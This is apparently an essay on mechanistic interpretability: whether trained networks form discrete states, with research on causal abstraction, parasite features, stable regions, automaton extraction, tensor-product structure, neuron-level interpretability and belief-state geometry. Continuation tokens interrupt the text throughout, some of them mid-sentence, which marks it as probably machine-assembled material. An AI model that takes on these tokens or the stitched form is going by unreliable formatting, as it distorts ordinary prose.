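Pierucci and colleagues call any set of states a property, so the parity network's 12 reachable states have 4,096 properties. Every property of a finite-precision network can be described by a finite list of its members, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that the list may be far too long for scientific use. Specifying an arbitrary property of a single 16-bit number takes 65,536 bits, one for each pattern. For a pair of such numbers it takes 537 megabytes, and for three it takes 35 terabytes. Most properties have no much shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than properties, so a partition that a person can state in a sentence is extremely unusual.

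The sign of h clearly passes the test for a representation, since it tracks whether the number of 1s is odd and determines the output. The magnitude tracks the number of 0s, but it is used only to compute later magnitudes. Whether it represents the number of 0s depends on whether that use is enough to pass the test.

A researcher could locate the sign of h, flip it and see the output reverse without noticing what the sign records. Pierucci and colleagues also warn that current methods may make networks look more familiar than they are, because most searches start from a human concept. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, using labels that someone has chosen. If a researcher labelled strings by their number of 0s, a probe would read the count, up to five, perfectly from the magnitude of h. The researcher might then conclude that the network's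 function was to count 0s.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a method for checking whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "the number of 1s so far is odd". They run the network on one input and copy the part of its activations that might hold the variable into a run on another input. If the output matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. In the parity network, copying the sign from a run on 1 into a run on 00 turns a positive output negative, as predicted. Copying the magnitude does not change the output.

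Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that uses real numbers. The task is to decide whether the relation between two inputs, same or different, matches the relation between two others. For the first two inputs, x and y, one pair of neurons computes max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). These neurons are equal, both 0, exactly when x = y. Dividing the pair's infinitely many possible values into "equal" and "unequal" therefore gives a two-valued variable for whether the first two inputs are the same.

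Geiger and colleagues built that network by hand. In a network trained for the same task, researchers had earlier found no separate sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They found a match after applying a rotation, which describes the same activation vectors using different axes. This raises the question of which redescriptions to allow.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restrictions, the test becomes empty. Under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The main steps are:

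1. If different inputs always lead to different internal states, the state reveals the input, and so reveals the value of any variable the algorithm would compute from it.
2. An unrestricted one-to-one map can rearrange the states so that this value has coordinates of its own.
3. After a researcher changes that value, the map can lead back to an internal state that produces the output the algorithm predicts, provided that such a state exists.

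The map effectively carries out the algorithm, using complete knowledge of the network. Finite precision does little to prevent this. In a fixed format, an unrestricted one-to-one map can be any rearrangement of the bit patterns. The proof that randomly initialised transformers give different inputs different states assumes real numbers, so rounding might make some short texts share a state. But the number format makes shared states unavoidable only for texts far longer than the prompts in these experiments.

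Experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. In one task, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible nonlinear maps to match Pythia models to a simple algorithm for this task. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. On the same-or-different task, the maps reached over 80% accuracy in an untrained network. Linear maps came close to a perfect match on the names task only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they have no formal reason to prefer linear maps.

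### Generalisation as a test

Geiger and colleagues connect this theorem to an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, then almost any object implements almost any computation. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers proposed that to implement a computation, an object must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The theorem shows that even requirements of this kind don't prevent trivial matches if any choice of parts is allowed.

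Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that such a map can match to it, but not that every match is an explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the match. For example, a child might be able to judge whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the pairs, the child should also succeed with up and down arrows. If the child fails, the proposed algorithm describes at best how the child handles shapes.

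Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their maps worked on held-out examples when the names had appeared in training, but failed on new names. But Geiger and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that the maps guaranteed by the theorem could not be learned. That was true of one algorithm in the experiments, for which accuracy stayed around 50%, while others reached near-perfect matches.

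Even a match that generalises may not show where in the network each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree under every corresponding intervention without this establishing the variables' locations. The same network can also align with the same algorithm in several ways, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

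### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones makes trivial matches harder to find, but doesn't rule them out. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment in which a language model makes its verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Somebody adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A researcher could choose a direction halfway between this neuron's axis and the direction that controls the verb. Copying activations along that direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man would carry over the gender signal and also push the verb towards the plural. It would look as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are".

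The paper calls this a parasite feature. Such a feature requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output, but the model doesn't have to connect the two. Similarly, in the parity network, the magnitude separates strings by their number of 0s and the sign controls the output. The paper proves that a linear map can link two such directions if the groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. It also proves a version for rotations, with stricter conditions.

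Sutter, Yao and colleagues then found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, they linked the gender of the subject to the number of the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and adding 18 and 11 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. They did not find a variable that reliably did this using rotations alone, but they did with the slightly more flexible map.

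The model's addition seems hardly to depend on the two dimensions the researchers found, although these had looked like a real step in its arithmetic. With those dimensions removed, the model still answered 98.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions instead gave an average of 99.1%. The model may, however, have compensated for the loss of the original two in other ways.

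The researchers found another sign of trouble when they moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but changing the answer required moving along the other. The result was different for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which Pythia-1B does perform. Prompts with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs could also control the output.

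## Discrete distinctions found in trained networks

A researcher who is free to choose the boundaries can find almost any distinction in a network. Boundaries that form during training and affect what later layers compute would be better evidence. A number format cannot supply such boundaries, because it is the same before and after training.

### Restored states

A device can take finitely many values and still be analog. In *Analog and Digital*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a computer that represents numbers by electrical resistance. In one version, the resistance varies smoothly as a contact slides along a wire. In another, it changes in steps as a switch with a very large but finite number of positions adds or removes 1-ohm resistors. Lewis counts both versions as analog. An FP32 activation is much like the stepped switch, since it also takes one of a very large but finite number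 of values.

John Haugeland, another philosopher, based the difference on copying. A digital device can read, write and transfer its data without loss, even though its parts are imperfect. Suppose a wire carries either 0 or 1 volt, and each copy adds an error of up to 0.1 volts. If every stage rounds its input to the nearer of the two voltages, the message survives a million copies. Without rounding, ten copies can turn a 0 into a 1.

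Computer hardware passes this test because transistors go through the voltages in between only very briefly, while switching. The blog post *Digital Dualism* (2021) explains this by comparing transistors to the stones of an abacus. In *Defining Digitalities I*, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that being digital is a feature of how a person or machine reads an object as symbols from a finite set, rather than of the object itself.

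The activations that the bits encode do not necessarily pass the test, because the hardware stores a slightly wrong activation just as accurately as the right one. Only later layers could correct such an error, and researchers have to perturb the activations and observe the output to find out whether they do.

### Stable regions

An early experiment of this kind found that trained transformers ignore many disturbances and react sharply to others. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of each, just after the first layer. Call these vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

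A + α(B − A),

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's final vector moved from its original position. If a network responded evenly, going halfway from A to B would produce about half of the total change.

Qwen2-0.5B responded unevenly when the prompts called for different continuations. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the second replaced "very" with "in". The model's top predictions were "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference in score between the two predictions changed in a similar way. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. These regions cover a substantial part of the distance between two prompts, so they are unrelated to the tiny plateaus that rounding creates.

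For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" or "dust" rising from an old book, the change was nearly a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that both prompts lie in the same region. This inference is weaker than the one from the jumps, because networks with random weights also produce nearly straight lines.

The team repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, though this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. To see the regions directly, the team took a flat slice through three prompts' vectors and coloured each point by which prompt's output it most resembled. Before training, the colours for OLMo-7B blended smoothly. During training,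 patches of solid colour appeared and their edges sharpened, and in some slices existing regions seemed to be splitting.

These regions are much coarser than the divisions that come with the architecture. Each neuron in the feedforward part of these models has a gate, whose sign roughly determines whether the neuron passes its signal on. Theorists often measure a network's complexity by counting polytopes, which are regions of activation space within which no gate changes sign. Along the line between two prompts with different meanings, Janiak and colleagues typically saw a single jump in the output, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign. They counted only last-layer gates whose sign differed between the two ends of the line, so the true number is probably higher.

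The team saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain why. They did not estimate the size or number of the regions directly. When they replaced the vector after the seventh layer instead of the first, the jump was still there but smoother.

Stable regions are good evidence that training can create discreteness, in the sense of distinctions that survive small disturbances, but they are not yet the states of a finite-state machine. A jump on these curves is a steep slope, so some vectors fall between regions, although text may rarely produce them. The experiment also measured the output only at the disturbed position. Later tokens can attend to that position, so two vectors that lead to the same next word could still affect the rest of the text differently. These curves therefore don't show whether the regions form a closed partition.

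Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, began from a related hypothesis, that paraphrases of a sentence share a locally stable region. For each prompt, they compared how the model's vector moves under paraphrasing with how it moves when the meaning changes. They then looked for directions v that make the ratio

(average squared movement along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared movement along v under paraphrasing)

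as large as possible. They found such directions at particular depths, and interventions on them indicated that they affect the output. This supports the idea that models disregard differences in wording. But a position along one of these directions can vary smoothly, and the method doesn't look for an edge where one meaning stops and another starts.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

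A recurrent network keeps its whole memory in one vector, which makes it easier to look for states. Extraction methods of the kind Kolen criticised depend on how the researcher divides up the possible vectors. In 1996, Omlin and Giles used a grid, cutting the range of every hidden unit into equal intervals. With two intervals per unit, the grid has 256 cells for a network of 8 units, the size they used, and about 10^30 for a network of 100. Clustering the vectors that the network actually visits avoids this growth, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters in advance, and too few will group together states that behave differently.

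*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) avoids choosing a partition of the network's states in advance. It uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network on the string. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, which string shows the mistake. No practical method can answer the second question exactly for a large network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a partition that starts as a single group and splits only when an input requires it.

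Suppose a network reports whether a string has an odd number of 1s, and L* has proposed the correct two-state machine, but the partition still has every vector in one group. The empty string and the string "1" lead to the same group but to different states of the machine, so either the machine or the partition is wrong. The network outputs "even" for the empty string and "odd" for "1", as the machine predicts. The partition is therefore too coarse, and the method fits a small classifier that splits the group in two. If the network's output had differed from the machine's on either string, L* would have used that string to revise its proposal.

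Each split adds only one group, however many hidden units there are, and every state of the final machine corresponds to some behaviour of the network on a real input. Some networks had classified every training and test string correctly, but the researchers used the extracted machines to find other strings that the networks got wrong. The machines therefore describe what the networks learned, even where that differs from the task.

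For some networks the machine grew past 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set limits on time and size and kept the last machine L* had produced. Even if the machine and the partition agree, both may still differ from the network on untested strings. L* always produces the smallest machine that fits the behaviour observed so far, so a small machine doesn't show that the network's vectors fall into equally few groups.

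### States that merge during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, looked at the vectors themselves and watched the groups form. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to report, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. The training data contained every string of up to 10 symbols. At each stage of training, they gave every string a state, and let two strings share a state only if they led to the same hidden vector.

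At first the network had few states and its outputs were random. It then grew a complete tree, in which every training string had its own state, so it had in effect memorised the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state and the machine was finite. At that point the error dropped suddenly for strings of all lengths, including those of 10,000 symbols.

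The network could fit the training data without merging states, since the tree already gives the right output for every training string. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity, meaning that nearby vectors produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings need the same output, and the network gets it right only for the first. Moving the second string's vector towards the first string's vector improves the second output, so training can pull the two together as a side effect of reducing the error.

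From a simplified model of two nearby vectors, they derived a condition for a complete merger. The two strings must need the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and

C < N × G^(n − m).

Here m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation and N is the number of continuations. G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances between vectors, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. If G is 1/2, each extra symbol in the shorter string doubles the right-hand side for the same N, so longer strings should merge more easily. Merging should also require enough data and small enough initial weights.

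The experiments fitted this account. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same outputs after every continuation, and mergers began only above a certain string length. When the researchers varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. Many equivalent states, especially those for short strings, never merged, so the final machine had far more than two states. A standard algorithm for merging equivalent states reduced it to the two-state machine for parity.

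This is probably the clearest case of training producing a new symbolic description. The groups are closed, they determine the output, and a person can say what they mean once the redundant ones are combined. Finite precision plays no part in the explanation, because the theory treats the vectors as continuous and the merging depends on nearby vectors having similar outputs, which is a property of smooth functions.

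The result is also narrow. It held for a different activation function and for other tasks defined by small random automata, but a finite-state machine can solve all of these tasks. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo a number, van Rossem and Saxe saw states merge in the attention pattern but not in the hidden layer. They add that an automaton may not fully describe a network that handles continuous or more complex data.

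### Fillers and roles in language models

Language models have to keep track of structure as well as separate states. If a network stored "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. In 1987, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called a tensor product representation. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each position in the structure, or role, has a vector r. The sentence is then stored as

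W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

In a small example without W and b, the letter A is 1, C is 3, the role "first" is (1, 1) and the role "second" is (1, −1). Then "CA" is 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2), and "AC" is (4, −2). Half the sum of the two numbers in the vector gives the first letter and half their difference gives the second, although neither number alone stands for a letter.

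In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks learn this arrangement without being built to. Their method, DISCOVER, trains a formula of this form to imitate a network's vectors, then substitutes the imitations for the originals in the network. A substitution counts as a success only if the whole output is correct.

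The first tests used small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. With roles that give each letter's position from both ends of the list, average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of design and task, and above 99% in the rest. The formula failed on networks that reverse lists when roles were counted only from the left. Roles based on each letter's neighbours also did worse, even though there were 729 of them, compared with 21 for positions from both ends. Because the formula can fail, its match is more convincing than those that unrestricted maps produce.

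McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence or list from the vector for the full stop after it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was perfect with both the models' own vectors and the formula's vectors. This shows that the vectors contain the structure, but a separate decoder can't show that the language models use it.

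For that, the team used GPT-OSS itself and six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for all of the input except the fixed instructions, then let it produce its answer. The best roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector also included the tokens before it. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

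The formula also made it possible to edit one part of an input. To change the third letter of a list from Z to U, the researchers subtract the formula's vector for "Z in third place" and add the one for "U in third place". Across 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS, the output changed as intended 90.3% of the time on average. Examples include:

- changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer moved from −14 to −34 (97.8% for edits of this kind),
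- moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject (98.0%),
- moving a prepositional phrase in the same way (89.2%),
- changing which function a line of code calls (95%).

When the team edited only the vector of the word concerned, changing the word still worked almost as well, but changing its position worked much less often. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's position and to spread information about structure over many positions.

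A network could pass these tests by storing "cats as subject" as a single unit, with no separate parts for "cats" and "subject". McCoy and colleagues therefore left certain combinations out when fitting the formula, then tested it on them. If the parts were not separate, the formula would place n unfamiliar words correctly only by chance, once in n! attempts. It did clearly better than chance for almost all the networks and tasks. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception, so the case for separate parts is weaker there, although the edits to arithmetic worked well.

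This is the language-model result that comes closest to discreteness in the sense of separate parts that stand for things. However, the fillers are the input tokens, which are already discrete before the network processes them. Roles such as "adjective describing the object" are better evidence, because the network has to work them out. But the researchers chose the roles in advance for tasks with a known structure, and they caution that a good fit doesn't prove the network uses every distinction in the formula. The network might use a simpler set of roles.

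The symbols are also only approximate. The decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors and 96% from the formula's imitations of them, although it had been trained on the originals. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have the symbolic structure plus some deviation, which the formula removes. Each stage of a digital circuit removes deviations from 0 or 1 volt, but this decoder did not remove the deviations in the vectors. The researchers leave open whether these deviations are noise or do something useful. The structure also does not depend on particular bit patterns, since a single edit changes every number in the vector by a precise amount.

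### Single neurons

A simpler possibility is that single neurons already correspond to concepts. For years most researchers thought otherwise, because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, a famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of these neurons. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them.

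Cammarata's explanation is that neurons develop by extending what they detect to related cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

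Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one thing. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Both Cammarata and Hilton could be right, since someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how millions of them work together.

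Other studies support the narrower claim that neurons are reasonable units to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some had several unrelated ones. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

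Anthropic published a similar result the same month, based on neurons' outputs instead of the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

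Even a neuron with one function is not a discrete state, because its activation can be small, medium or large. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The vector may have a clear meaning, but someone has to pick a threshold to turn the activation into a label such as "Titanic" or "not Titanic". For Cammarata's Titanic neuron, the threshold changes what the label covers, because strong activations are about the ship, while weak ones extend to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period.

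Tigges and colleagues give one reason to set the threshold high. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their observed range, and the descriptions were also most accurate there. This suggests that a neuron behaves more like a switch than its number format would imply, but its influence fades gradually as the activation weakens, and the paper doesn't report a sharp cutoff.

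A description made of neurons would also be long. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models have to keep active on each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's study. In the four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
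|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own figure is also less favourable when it includes the expert that processes every token, which the company left untouched. Under the company's rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% when only the other experts count. A reader with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still face 286,000 labels for a single token. The full description could be too large to check even if each label were intelligible.

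### Graded beliefs

Some tasks have no small set of states to find, even when the source of the data does. Suppose a hidden switch is set to X or Y. Before each symbol, it flips with probability 1/10. It then produces "a" with probability 3/4 if it is at X and 1/4 if it is at Y, and otherwise produces "b". Somebody who sees only the symbols can't know the setting, but can work out the probability p that it is X. The possible flip first changes p to

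q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

After an "a", the new value of p is 3q/(1 + 2q). After a "b", it is q/(3 − 2q).

An "a" raises p from 0.5 to 0.75, a second "a" raises it to 0.875, and a third to 0.923. A "b" after the first "a" would instead lower it to 0.4375. Further a's keep raising p towards about 0.948, but in exact arithmetic p never reaches that limit, so it can take infinitely many values. Each value gives a different probability that the next symbol is an "a", such as 0.6 after one "a" and 0.65 after two.

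The switch has two states, but a perfect predictor of its output needs infinitely many. Dividing the values of p into "probably X" and "probably Y" gives a readable summary, but this division isn't closed and makes the predictions worse. A fixed number format would limit how many values of p a network could store, and a wider format would allow more, whereas parity needs two states in any format.

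Trained transformers appear to learn graded beliefs of this kind. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from sources with a few hidden states. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs are points in a triangle and form an intricate fractal pattern. They fitted a linear map from the trained network's residual stream to the triangle, and the mapped vectors reproduced the pattern. An automaton with a few labelled states could not represent most of this pattern.

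These sources are artificial, as are the parity strings in van Rossem and Saxe's experiment. Together, the two results suggest that the task strongly influences whether a network's states are discrete. A network can merge its states into a few groups when the future depends on only a few distinctions, but it must keep a graded quantity when accurate prediction requires one. Predicting ordinary text probably requires both discrete distinctions, such as whether a bracket is still open, and graded quantities, such as how likely a speaker is to be joking.

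### Circular features

A single feature can also combine discrete labels with continuous geometry. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moving a vector along the circle changed the answer.

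A researcher could divide the circle into seven arcs and label each with a day. This partition would work well for many purposes, because the current day and the number of days to add determine the resulting day. But the labels alone don't explain why the days lie in a circle. With seven unrelated symbols, adding zero to six days takes a table with 49 entries. On a circle, each day is about 51 degrees past the previous one, so every entry follows from adding two angles. Saturday plus four days passes the starting point and lands on Wednesday without a separate rule for the end of the week.
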